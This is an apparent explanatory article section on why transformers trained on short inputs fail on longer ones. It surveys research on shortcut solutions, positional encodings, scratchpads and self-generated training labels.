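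In two-stage networks, each layer's role depends on the size of the gap to the next number. When the next number is very close, the first layer can often find it alone. In many of these networks, switching off the second layer caused no errors at gaps of 1. When the next number is far away, the second layer finds it. Gatmiry and colleagues confirmed this by forcing each layer to attend to a wrong number. Redirecting the second layer nearly always changed the output to that number. Redirecting the first layer's direct contribution often did the same at a gap of 1 but had almost no effect at a gap of 20. For medium gaps, the researchers think the first layer supplies an upper limit, so the second has to search only between the current number and that limit.

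A small change to the starting weights determined which solution emerged. In an experiment with 128 possible values, 26% of networks became two-stage when the weights in both layers started at a typical size of 0.01. That share rose to 100% when the researchers raised the second layer's starting size to 0.013, and fell to zero when they instead raised the first layer's to 0.012. They suggest that the layer with larger starting weights learns first and that, if this is the first layer, it may solve the task before the second becomes useful.

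This control is encouraging for anyone who wants networks that work on longer inputs, but it has limits. Some networks that were steered too strongly towards the second layer generalized less well, even though they counted as two-stage. The failure also depends on the network's design, since networks with two attention heads per layer (two separate attention calculations side by side) sorted long lists correctly even with only one layer. One-layer networks therefore don't always fail on longer lists, but a perfect score at the training length didn't show whether they would.

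### The simpler solution is sometimes the safer one

Gatmiry and colleagues found that neither two-stage nor single-stage networks were always more reliable. They trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, again with 16 numbers but with 4,096 possible values and repeats allowed. Some networks used the second attention layer and some did not, and this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

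The explanation again lies in which inputs become common. The two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is unusual in a list of 16 and frequent in a long one. Single-stage networks handled these lists better but were worse at some lists with repeated numbers. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of a₁ and each of n copies of the second-smallest number has a score of a₂. For the minimum to receive more weight than all the copies together, the network needs

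a₁ − a₂ > log n

So each additional copy requires a sharper distinction. The researchers suspect a second layer helps with this, but on long lists the crowding near the minimum mattered more.

In a third task, networks had to make change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. As in the sorting task, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better on larger inputs, here larger sets of coins, but the networks formed a continuous range instead of two groups.

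Someone who switched off the second layer could therefore sort the networks into groups without knowing which group to trust. They would need either correct answers for longer inputs or an understanding of which difficulties grow with length to decide. Gatmiry and colleagues had both, because an ordinary program can easily solve their tasks.

### Shortcuts in other tasks

Earlier studies had found shortcuts in several other kinds of computation. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols. The parity automaton, for example, has two states and switches between them whenever it reads a 1, so its state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

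Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly than usual, to mean any solution with far fewer layers than the input has symbols. Such a shortcut can be exactly right. For example, a network can combine the effects of neighbouring pairs of symbols, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, covering T symbols in about log₂ T rounds, or seven for 100 symbols. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can represent such a solution for every automaton with a fixed number of states.

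Training produced less robust solutions. For each of the 19 automata tested, the best of 20 networks exceeded 99% accuracy on random sequences of 100 symbols. The networks had seen at most a million sequences, far too few to memorize all the possible ones. But accuracy on parity dropped when the share of 1s moved away from one half, and dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks maintained perfect accuracy in both cases.

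Liu and colleagues think the transformers counted the 1s and then used a learned rule to decide whether the count was odd. Such a rule can fail on counts that were rare in training. For example, fewer than one in a million random 100-bit sequences have more than 75 1s. Liu and colleagues did not fully trace this procedure inside the networks, but it would explain why, among sequences of the same length, those with more 1s were harder. When they trained transformers to write out the intermediate states and favour recent states, the failures disappeared.

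Language models have shown similar behaviour in arithmetic. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with factors of up to four digits. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training well past the point where the score stopped improving, at a cost of $50,000, did not help with larger problems.

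The researchers then looked at how the model could be partly right on problems it could not solve. They measured how far some input digits X determine an output digit Y by the relative information gain,

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The value is 1 if X fixes Y completely. The last digits of two factors fix the last digit of their product, and the leading digits of the factors reveal much about its leading digit. Models learned both patterns, which are also the parts that Zaremba and Sutskever's networks got right in 8 × 786463.

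Dziri and colleagues also broke each problem into partial calculations and found that these had occurred much more often in training for problems the model answered correctly. This fits the idea that the model was matching familiar fragments rather than applying a general method, but it is a correlation, and the researchers could not inspect the model's internal activity. When models wrote out their steps for multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the steps. The correct answers must often have come from something other than the written steps, possibly from products the model had memorized earlier.

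*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked inside models including Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J as they solved short problems such as 226 − 68, with no extra training. In Llama 3, one neuron (a single unit of the network) became active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. Other neurons responded to other patterns in the numbers. The model gave the correct answer, 158, because many of these rough rules raised its probability at once.

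About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and 91% of the most important neurons matched a rule that people could recognize. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". It differs from a memorized table because each rule covers many problems, and it also differs from column-by-column subtraction. A rule for results between 150 and 180 wouldn't help much with 20-digit numbers, so a model that relied on such rules would need new ones for each new range. The models studied date from 2021 to 2024, so the finding may not apply to newer ones.

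### Why exact solutions become harder to hit

Training rewards a network for being right at the training lengths. Many settings of its weights may achieve this, but only some of them also work at greater lengths. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) studied one-layer transformers that read strings of 0s and 1s. They calculated the probability that a network is right on every input of length n when each weight is chosen at random within fixed limits, and how quickly this probability shrinks as n grows.

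They compared this probability with the results of training 20 networks per task on strings of up to 51 symbols. The test strings were ten times as long, and guessing would get half the answers right.

| Task | Probability of an exact solution shrinks like | Average accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Report the first symbol | does not shrink | 100% |
| Say whether 1s are in the majority | 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
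| Report the symbol at a requested position | 1/n³ | 59.6% |

If these rates hold at the lengths tested, exact solutions are about 16 times rarer at 511 symbols than at 51 for the majority task, and about 1,000 times rarer for the position task. Yet the networks can represent an exact solution to the position task, and they learned the task well at the training lengths.

The calculation also shows what goes wrong. To report the symbol at position k, attention must peak exactly there. The difference in score between position k + Δ and position k is

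Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ)

where χ, ℓ, φ and δ are combinations of the network's weights. This difference has to be negative for every other position, which requires χ and ℓ to be almost zero. Since k² multiplies χ, an error too small to matter at position 50 has 100 times the effect at position 500. Among 100 trained networks, those with smaller values of χ, adjusted for training length, tended to be more accurate on unseen lengths, with a rank correlation of −0.655.

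Zhu and Chiang then changed the attention formula so that this term could no longer grow with k². The probability of an exact solution now shrank only like 1/n, and average accuracy at ten times the training length rose from 59.6% to 85.1%. But accuracy doesn't always rise and fall with this probability. When they added a certain positional encoding to the majority network, exact solutions became much rarer, yet accuracy rose slightly, to 87.5%. Training doesn't choose weights uniformly at random, so it can favour general solutions that are rare or miss ones that are common.

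## Do better positional encodings make longer inputs safe?

Zhu and Chiang improved accuracy on long inputs by changing how attention compares positions, which suggests that failures there may come from a fixable flaw in the encoding. If so, a perfect score on checked cases would be much stronger evidence that a network with the right encoding is also accurate on longer ones.

### What changes when the input grows

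An absolute encoding gives each position its own pattern of numbers. Some models, including GPT-3, learn these patterns during training and have none for positions past a fixed limit. The original transformer computes them from waves:

sin(p / 10000^(2k/d)) and cos(p / 10000^(2k/d))

Here p is the position, d is the number of entries in the token's vector, and k indexes the pairs of entries. The formula gives a pattern for every position, but the network was trained only on the patterns for positions in its training range.

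Long inputs also dilute attention, because the weights have to add up to one. Suppose the token the network needs scores 5 points higher than every other token. Among n tokens it receives a weight of

e^5 / (e^5 + n − 1)

which is 79% for 40 tokens and 27% for 400. To keep the weight steady, the network must either widen the gap as the input grows or push down the scores of most other tokens, which some encodings do.

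### One sum under different encodings

Suppose a network writes 29+57=86 from left to right, with one token per character. To write the 6, it needs the last digits of the two numbers being added, 9 and 7, which are 5 and 2 tokens before its latest token, the 8. In 329+457=786, those digits are 7 and 3 tokens before the 8. If both numbers and their sum have n digits, the distances are 2n + 1 and n.

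With an absolute encoding, the network has to learn a new pair of positions for every length. Relative encodings supply distances instead. The most common one in large language models is RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position i and a key at position j, each pair adds

|q||k| cos((i − j)θ + a)

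to the score, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two pairs, θ is the rotation per token and a depends on what the tokens contain. A rule such as "look five tokens back" then works anywhere in the input, but a longer sum needs a different rule. The slowest pairs also turn very little over a short training input, so long distances produce angles that never occurred in training.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which Press, Smith and Lewis introduced in *Train Short, Test Long* (2022), subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

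q·k/√d − m(i − j)

Designers fix m before training and give each attention head a different value. The penalty limits dilution but can reduce attention to tokens that matter. In a 100-digit sum, the two digits to be added are 201 and 100 tokens back, so a head with m = 1/2 lowers their scores by 100.5 and 50. A head with m = 1/256 lowers them by less than 1. The language model T5 uses a softer version, with learned adjustments for different distances and one adjustment shared by all distances above a threshold.

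FIRE (functional interpolation for relative positions), which Li, You and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares the distance with how much input there has been so far. It adds to the score

f(ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i))), where ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

Here f is a small trained network, and c and L are trained numbers. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so longer inputs don't push it out of the trained range. But neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart as the input grows. With c = 0.1 and L small enough to ignore, the fractions for 3 and 4 tokens back differ by 0.11 in the three-digit sum, while those for 100 and 101 tokens back differ by only 0.003 in a 100-digit sum.

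Randomized positions let a network train on large position numbers without long inputs. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) draw whole numbers at random from a range much longer than the training inputs, sort them, and assign them to the tokens in order. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, draw fractions between 0 and 1 instead. When the trained network is used, its n tokens get evenly spaced positions:

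p_i = (2i − 1) / (2 max(n_train, n))

When an input is twice as long as those in training, its tokens are half as far apart, but random training positions will often have been that close. The network still has to find the matching digits from their order.

A transformer can also work without any positional encoding (NoPE) if tokens cannot attend to later ones. Suppose that, at position i, a head spreads its attention evenly over the first i tokens and reads a 1 from the start token and a 0 from all the others. Its output is 1/i, which identifies the position. This signal also fades at later positions, since 1/10 and 1/11 differ by 0.009 but 1/100 and 1/101 by only 0.0001.

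Abacus embeddings, from *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), give each digit an index for its position in its number. The network reads and writes numbers with the last digit first, so 29 + 57 = 86 becomes 92 + 75 = 68, and the 9, the 7 and the 6 all have index 1. In training, the count starts from a random value instead of 1, so that the network also learns to use indices larger than its training numbers would need.

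| Encoding | What locates the 9 and the 7 in 29 + 57 | The same digits in 329 + 457 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | positions 2 and 5 | positions 3 and 7 |
| RoPE, ALiBi | 5 and 2 tokens back | 7 and 3 tokens back |
| FIRE (c = 0.1) | fractions 0.76 and 0.34 | fractions 0.77 and 0.38 |
| Randomized | order, with varying gaps | order, with varying gaps |
| NoPE | order alone | order alone |
| Abacus | index 1 and index 1 | index 1 and index 1 |

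Only Abacus lines up the columns for the network at every length, which it can do because its designers knew how people add. The network still has to learn to add the digits and handle the carries.

### Early comparisons and the addition results

In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared sinusoidal encodings, RoPE, ALiBi, T5's method and no positional encoding (NoPE). They trained transformers with about 107 million weights on ten tasks, including copying, addition and sorting, with three seeds for each combination of task and encoding. On most tasks, they trained on inputs of length up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40.

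Nearly all the networks had perfect or nearly perfect scores at the training lengths, so those scores gave no reason to prefer one encoding. On longer inputs, NoPE had the best average rank, followed by T5's method, then ALiBi, with RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding last. NoPE also needs no extra computation. But the ranks are only relative, so even the best of the five encodings can still give wrong answers on most longer inputs.

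Kazemnejad and colleagues also proved that the first layer of a NoPE network can recover each token's position and that later layers can use it to compute distances between tokens. In trained NoPE networks, the attention patterns were most similar to those of T5's method and least similar to those of RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding. So the networks had probably learned something like a relative encoding, although similar attention patterns don't prove that the computation is the same.

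The addition results from 2024 were much better. McLeish and colleagues trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Their best networks combined Abacus embeddings with changes to the architecture, including layers that the network applies repeatedly. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues got a standard transformer to generalize from 40-digit to 100-digit addition. They used FIRE encodings with randomized positions, wrote the digits in reverse order and put matching markers in front of digits in the same column.

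These results show that much of the networks' trouble with adding long numbers came from how position was encoded, but not that the networks had learned to add in general. Price and colleagues' networks also did well on long random sums but failed on sums with long carries. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on long sums varied greatly with the starting weights and the order of the training data. Two networks with the same encoding could both add 40-digit numbers well but differ widely in accuracy at 100 digits.

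### Comparisons from 2026

In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, Faria and Candido Junior (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of length 1 to 40 and tested them on lengths 41 to 120. The networks wrote out intermediate steps where a task had any. For each encoding and task, the table gives the share of completely correct answers from the best of ten seeds.

| Task | ALiBi | FIRE | NoPE | RoPE |
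|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 27% | 23% | 16% | 6% |
| Moving around a five-step cycle | 56% | 44% | 19% | 7% |
| Reversing a string | 21% | 19% | 18% | 5% |
| Duplicating a string | 65% | 28% | 24% | 5% |
| Modular arithmetic | 38% | 42% | 19% | 4% |
| Binary addition | 20% | 19% | 22% | 6% |

ALiBi led on four tasks and NoPE came third on five. This order is very different from the one Kazemnejad and colleagues found. None of the transformers was reliable, though. The best result in the table was 65%, the same score a network would get if it were always right up to length 92 and always wrong after that.

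Faria and Candido Junior also tested neural Turing machines, networks with a separate memory that they read and write by moving from cell to cell. For every task, at least one of these networks was right on all the longer test inputs. The tasks can therefore be learned from short examples, despite the transformers' failures. Changing the architecture helped far more than changing the encoding, but only 35% of the runs with the standard version and 55% with the new version were perfect.

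Altabaa and colleagues tried nine encodings, and which one worked depended on the task. Networks with sinusoidal encodings could report the symbol at a requested position if that position was among the first 20. Networks with relative encodings could find the previous occurrence of a symbol and report what came after it. For nested brackets of one type with no limit on depth, only NoPE (no positional encoding) with an added start token worked, and only in one of three network sizes with one of five seeds. They compared length generalization with theory on 16 tasks. On 10 of these, including binary addition, none of the 135 networks passed.

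Both studies changed the input length, which changes positions and distances together. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) separated the two by keeping every input at 256 tokens. They trained networks to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens and tested them on delays of up to 120.

All the networks did well at the trained delays. At longer delays, NoPE did best and RoPE worst, even though every test position had appeared in training. So an encoding that only keeps position numbers within the trained range would not be enough. When Nevermann and Gros raised the longest training delay from 5 to 50, accuracy on unseen delays improved, but more slowly than the training range grew. During testing, they gave the networks the correct earlier tokens for each prediction, so mistakes could not build up as they would if the networks relied on their own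 output.

Shimizu and colleagues, by contrast, found that randomized positions did at least as well as NoPE. On a copying task, a sinusoidal encoding with random positions was about 80% accurate at twice the training length, while NoPE was only about 20% accurate at 1.5 times the training length. Training and test positions had to be distributed the same way. With RoPE, average accuracy on longer inputs was 83.7%, but it fell to zero when training positions came from a bell curve and test positions remained evenly spaced. When test positions followed the same curve, accuracy was 81.9%. The method accepts inputs of any length, but Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy still declines as inputs get longer.

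### Why the rankings disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) analysed a single attention head that uses only position, and proved when a relative encoding lets it keep finding the right token as the input grows. The distance to that token must settle on one value for all but a vanishing share of positions, and the encoding must be able to give that distance the highest score. The proof assumes that the score has a single highest peak.

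"Copy the previous token" meets the first condition, because the distance is always 1. Copying the first half of an input into the second half does not, because the distance grows with the input. The distances 2n + 1 and n in the addition example also grow, although addition as a whole is outside the theorem because its answers depend on the digits themselves. Absolute encodings suit tasks that need a fixed position, such as always reporting the first token. A study's ranking of encodings therefore depends on how many of its tasks need a fixed distance, a fixed position or a growing distance.

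ALiBi shows why the second condition matters. Its penalty grows linearly with distance, so a head that uses position alone always scores the current token highest and can't pick out the previous one. Han and colleagues' one-layer networks with ALiBi copied the previous token correctly only 18% of the time at three times the training length. Networks with two layers and four heads per layer copied it correctly every time, so results from small networks may not carry over to larger ones.

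Network size also affects NoPE. Nevermann and Gros found that small NoPE networks had trouble even with the trained delays, while ALiBi and RoPE were much more stable. Their main networks used 512-entry vectors, and Kazemnejad and colleagues also used fairly large networks. Faria and Candido Junior used 64-entry vectors and about 250,000 weights. The smaller size could explain why NoPE did so much worse in their study, but nobody has repeated the comparison with only the size changed.

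The studies also use different scoring methods. Kazemnejad and colleagues averaged ranks, while Faria and Candido Junior reported the best of ten seeds, which favours an encoding that does very well on one seed even if it does badly on the rest. RoPE did poorly in all three direct comparisons by Kazemnejad, Faria and Nevermann and their co-authors. But it suits tasks that depend on a fixed distance between tokens. In Han and colleagues' one-layer networks, it was essentially perfect at copying the token five places back.

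### Choosing an encoding without the answers

Abacus is the best evidence that encodings can solve the problem. It removes an identifiable cause of failure, and networks that use it can add numbers five times as long as any in training. But its designers already knew which digits belong together in addition. If a program scrambles a number in an unfamiliar way, we may not know which digits belong together.

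Without such knowledge, researchers usually compare encodings by their scores on longer inputs, which can't be computed without the correct answers. Nevermann and Gros trained five networks for each setting and presented the one with the highest total accuracy over delays of 1 to 120, most of which were absent from training. They argue that this is reasonable for testing whether a design can work at all, and report that their five runs differed little. Faria and Candido Junior, like Altabaa and colleagues, also reported the network that did best at the test lengths. Nobody could select a network this way on an uncheckable problem, because there would be no correct answers to score it against.

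Choosing the encoding on other tasks, where answers to long inputs are available, may not work, because no encoding that Altabaa and colleagues studied worked across tasks. Even with the right encoding, the result could depend on the training seed. If only one network in five works, a network picked at random has a four in five chance of being a bad one.

A better reply is to choose networks by their accuracy at intermediate lengths. Someone could train on inputs up to length 40, compare networks at 60 and use the best one at 120. This needs no answers at the final length, and it would reject many of the networks described above. But it works only if the networks that do well at 60 also do well at 120. Faria and Candido Junior's new memory networks were nearly perfect just past the training range, but between lengths 70 and 120 the accuracy of many runs dropped abruptly, sometimes to zero.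 A test at 60 could not have separated these runs from the ones that stayed perfect. A test at 120 would have, but we still wouldn't know whether the networks that passed it would also do well at 240.

Han and colleagues offer a way to compare encodings before any network is trained. They fit the position scores of a single head so that it finds the right token at every position up to a training length L₀. They then apply the same scores to a longer input of length L and calculate

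α_L = (new positions where the right token scores highest) / (all new positions tested)

RoPE gets α_L = 1 for copying the previous token and 0 for copying half the input. Calculating α_L requires no training data or answers to long problems, so people could do it for lengths at which they can't check any output.

They tested the score on 35 combinations of encoding and task, training one-layer networks up to length 20 and testing them up to length 80. The six combinations that generalized all scored 1, and the other 29 scored 0.36 or less. In networks with two and four layers, combinations with high scores still had good accuracy more than 90% of the time, but many with low scores also succeeded. The score is therefore more useful for finding encodings that are likely to work than for ruling others out.

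A simple rule, relative encodings for fixed distances and absolute ones for fixed positions, predicted the results about as well as the score did. The score also describes the fitted head, and a trained network can learn a different solution. When the task was to attend to the first token, RoPE scored 0.80 at length 30, but trained networks were right only 13% of the time. Even when an encoding allows a solution that works at every length, fitting to short inputs may not find it. Han and colleagues proved that sinusoidal encodings allow such a solution for copying the previous token, yet the fitted head scored only 0.45 at length 60 and 0.34 at length 128.

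Most importantly, computing α_L requires knowing which token the network should attend to at every position. People may know this for a long program if the network writes out every step, because the program's text determines which earlier values each step uses. But then the network has to write as many steps as the program runs. If it is supposed to reach the output of 10^30 passes by a shorter route, nobody can say which tokens it should attend to, so α_L can't be computed.

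## Do written steps and staged training carry a network to longer problems?

Writing out every step takes as much work as running the program, so it isn't feasible for the loop with 10^30 passes. It may still help a network trained on short problems solve somewhat longer ones. Researchers have also tried training networks in stages, with longer problems at each stage, sometimes using the network's own answers as labels. Training on those answers is closest to what uncheckable problems would require, because nobody can supply other labels for them.

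### Why written steps help

The parity task is to decide whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the string 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 as an example. A network that answers immediately has to combine all eight bits within its fixed number of layers, and changing any single bit changes the answer. Liu and colleagues think their transformers counted the 1s, a method that can fail on unfamiliar counts.

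The task is much easier if the network writes a running total, which is 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd:

| Bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last total is 0, so the number of 1s is even. Each total t_k depends only on the previous total and the current bit b_k:

t_k = (t_{k−1} + b_k) mod 2

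This rule has only four cases, and even short training strings contain all of them. A network that answers directly has to be right on about 10^12 possible 40-bit strings.

Writing steps also lets the available computation grow with the length of the string. When a six-layer network answers directly, information passes through six layers. If the network writes eight totals for an 8-bit string and then the answer, it produces nine tokens, and information can pass through 54 layers in sequence. For 40 bits, it can pass through 246. Nye and colleagues suggested that writing a token rounds off small internal errors. A value that is slightly off still becomes a clean 0 or 1, but a wrong token carries its error into the next step.

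### Early results with scratchpads

The first scratchpad experiments used models far weaker than today's. In 2021, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) language models with between 2 million and 1 billion weights on 100,000 addition problems of up to eight digits. Without a scratchpad, all the models failed completely on nine- and ten-digit problems, but with one, accuracy on these problems rose steadily with model size.

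The models apparently needed to write the steps when answering. The researchers tested whether the steps had helped only by giving the models more information during training. They took models trained with a scratchpad, trained them to answer directly, and found no significant benefit from the scratchpad training.

Nye and colleagues also trained a model with 137 billion weights to predict what Python programs do, line by line, including the value of every variable after each line. Writing these steps raised accuracy on short artificial programs from 20% to 41.5%. On programs written by people, written steps at first did worse than direct prediction, with 5.1% of programs correct on all three test inputs against 10.3%. The researchers then added 17,000 programs written by the model to the training data, with correct steps from an interpreter. Accuracy with written steps rose to 17.3%, while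 direct prediction fell to 5.1%. Adding other kinds of data raised accuracy with written steps to 26.6%. These tests used new programs but not deliberately longer ones, so only the addition experiment measured length generalization.

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models from Google's LaMDA family, with 244 million to 64 billion weights, on short problems and tested them on longer ones. The tasks were parity and small Python programs that assign true-or-false values to variables. The parity strings had up to about 20 bits in training and up to 40 in testing. The programs had 3 to 8 lines in training and up to 19 in testing. The models were almost perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer problems, and the largest did little better than the smallest. Fine-tuning them to write out the steps didn't fix this.

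Worked examples in the prompt were more successful. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a story about a coin that some people flip and others don't. They showed a 128-billion-weight model a few short solutions, then tested it on stories with up to 20 people, without any further training. The model solved the longer stories with good but imperfect accuracy. The prompt numbered each person in both the story and the solution, which may have helped the model keep track of its position.

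Fine-tuning the model on prompts with worked examples improved its performance on long parity problems, but on Python programs it had no clear advantage over ordinary scratchpad fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues think this is because the model could already follow the coin flips in the parity problems before fine-tuning, but had to learn to follow the programs.

In their 2023 comparison of positional encodings, Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained networks to use a scratchpad on the mathematical and reasoning tasks. Scratchpads helped with longer inputs only on addition, whatever the encoding or format.

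The formats have five parts, each of which can be switched on or off. With all five on, the network begins 53726 + 1917 by copying the digits 6 and 7, writing the calculation, writing the result 3, updating the carry to 1, and copying the remaining digits. The best combination of parts differed between tasks and between encodings, so choosing a format for uncheckable problems is as difficult as choosing an encoding for them.

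### Finding the right place

Computing parity one bit at a time takes only four rules, one for each combination of the running total and the next bit, yet models that wrote out the running totals still failed on long strings. Anil and colleagues found that when the input was longer than any in training, even the first few totals were often wrong, so the failures could not come only from small errors adding up.

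The researchers first suspected that the failures came from the positional encoding and the models' tendency to stop at familiar lengths. To remove both causes, they added filler tokens so that every problem had the same total length and the relevant bit was always the same distance away. This helped, but the models still did poorly on long strings.

The remaining problem was irrelevant tokens. If the input is 1 1 0 1 1 and the network has written the totals 1 0 0, it needs only the fourth bit and the latest total to write the next one. When Anil and colleagues hid everything else, the networks generalized perfectly to the longer strings. Irrelevant input bits did more damage than old totals. So the networks could learn the rule but could not reliably find the tokens to apply it to. As with Abacus embeddings, the remedy depended on researchers knowing which tokens matter.

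In the automata experiments of Liu and colleagues, written states did not improve length generalization without the built-in preference for recent tokens. When a network computes a running total, that preference helps it find the latest state, which is always nearby, but the next input bit may be far away. In the addition experiments of Kazemnejad and colleagues, the two encodings that did best, NoPE and T5's method, led networks to attend to both nearby and distant tokens.

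### Longer problems need longer scratchpads

A scratchpad that copies the remaining digits at every step keeps them close by, but it grows quickly. For two n-digit numbers, the copies alone contain

2(n − 1) + 2(n − 2) + … + 2 = n(n − 1)

digits. That is 56 digits for eight-digit numbers and 9,900 for 100-digit numbers. Length was already a problem for Nye and colleagues, whose model could write at most 512 tokens. Of 500 test programs written by people, only 212 had steps that fitted within this limit for all three inputs.

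More recent models have much more room for written steps, but long scratchpads can still hurt performance. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true. Some models wrote a proof first, while others answered directly. The researchers trained them on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer ones.

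Writing proofs generally helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short, but it hurt on two narrower families of statements. One concerned the pigeonhole principle, that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. Proofs of these statements can be extremely long, and models with 7 billion weights did up to 50 percentage points worse when they wrote proofs than when they answered directly.

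The models that wrote proofs made fewer wrong judgements, but they often never finished and so gave no answer. A supervisor would notice a missing answer. Sometimes, though, a correct final answer followed an invalid proof, which is harder to notice. Tong and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct proofs, so the results may differ for models that learn to write their own reasoning through reinforcement learning.

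A model can limit the length by working in segments and carrying only a summary from one segment to the next. In the Sudoku experiments from *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, the segments stayed about as long as in training while the total amount of reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. The paper describes this as significantly simpler than ordinary length generalization, because no segment is unusually long. For the program with 10^30 passes, a summary could contain just the current number and the number of passes so far, but the model would still have to work through every pass.

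### Training on self-generated answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, made use of the fact that networks often get slightly longer problems right. They began with correct answers to short problems. In each later round r, they generated new problems x that were slightly harder and added the pairs

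(x, M_{r−1}(x))

to the training data, where M_{r−1}(x) is the answer from the previous round's network. They then trained on the old and new data together and repeated the process. No correct answers to the harder problems entered the training.

Most of the networks were small transformers with 14 million weights and no positional encoding. For addition with the last digit first, the network started with two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. Each round raised the maximum length by one digit and added 50,000 sums that the network had answered itself. The network eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

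On harder tasks, the researchers needed filters to remove bad answers. The first discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch, because wrong answers to unfamiliar problems were often missing digits or steps. The second kept an answer only if enough networks, trained from different seeds, agreed on it. Neither filter requires knowing the right answer, although the length filter requires knowing roughly how long it should be.

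| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Filter | Range reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | none | 100 digits |
| Copying a string | 10 characters | none | 120 characters |
| Addition, first digit first | 10 digits | length | about 75 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | length and vote | 9 × 9 digits |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | vote | 30 moves |

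The filters greatly improved accuracy. Without them, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit multiplication was only 13.7% after seven rounds, and accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed within ten. On five-digit by six-digit multiplication, single networks were right 31% of the time on average, but answers shared by at least four of five networks were right 93.3% of the time. For mazes, this voting worked about as well as an outside program that checked whether each move was legal.

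This is strong evidence that a network can get far beyond the problems for which people supply answers. But a vote can't remove mistakes that all the networks share, such as the failures on long carries that Price and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues also drew their numbers at random, so near-perfect accuracy on their sums is weak evidence that the networks can handle long carries.

The researchers also needed correct answers to measure how far the process had worked. In one version, they used test accuracy to decide how quickly to increase the difficulty, which reduced the rounds needed to reach 10 × 10 multiplication from 41 to 19. They acknowledge that people usually wouldn't have this information and would need some other indicator.

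Staged training also requires that someone can generate harder problems and rank them by difficulty, and that the network can already solve some problems just beyond its training range. Lee and colleagues write that multiplication without written steps fails this last requirement. Staged training doesn't shorten a long computation, so a network that writes every step would still have to write 10^30 steps to label a single run of the looping program.

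### How errors feed back

If a network's answers to 20-digit sums contain mistakes, the next network learns from those mistakes and becomes less accurate at 21 digits. Its answers then make the following round worse. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche.

To find out how many mistakes a network can tolerate, researchers added wrong answers after rounds 5 and 20 of training on addition and continued for five more rounds. Accuracy crashed once errors passed a certain level, which was higher after round 20 than after round 5. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits or digits that were off by one, did more damage than random numbers, probably because a network can learn them as a pattern.

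Continued training reinforced old mistakes, further lowering accuracy on 19-digit sums that an earlier network had answered wrongly. This didn't always prevent progress, because a network could memorize a few wrong sums as exceptions and still add longer numbers correctly. When networks began with less than 98% accuracy at 11 digits, training on more of their own answers made them worse.

People who lack the right answers would therefore need another way to tell whether the error rate is still low enough. According to *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026), theoretical understanding of when such staged training works is still limited.

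Similar methods do work with language models. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that learns from a small set of labelled easy questions and then labels harder ones itself over three rounds. With labels for 10% of the data, it outperformed a standard reinforcement learning method that had labels for all of it. Its own labels became more accurate with each round, even as the questions got harder.

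### Building answers from easier parts

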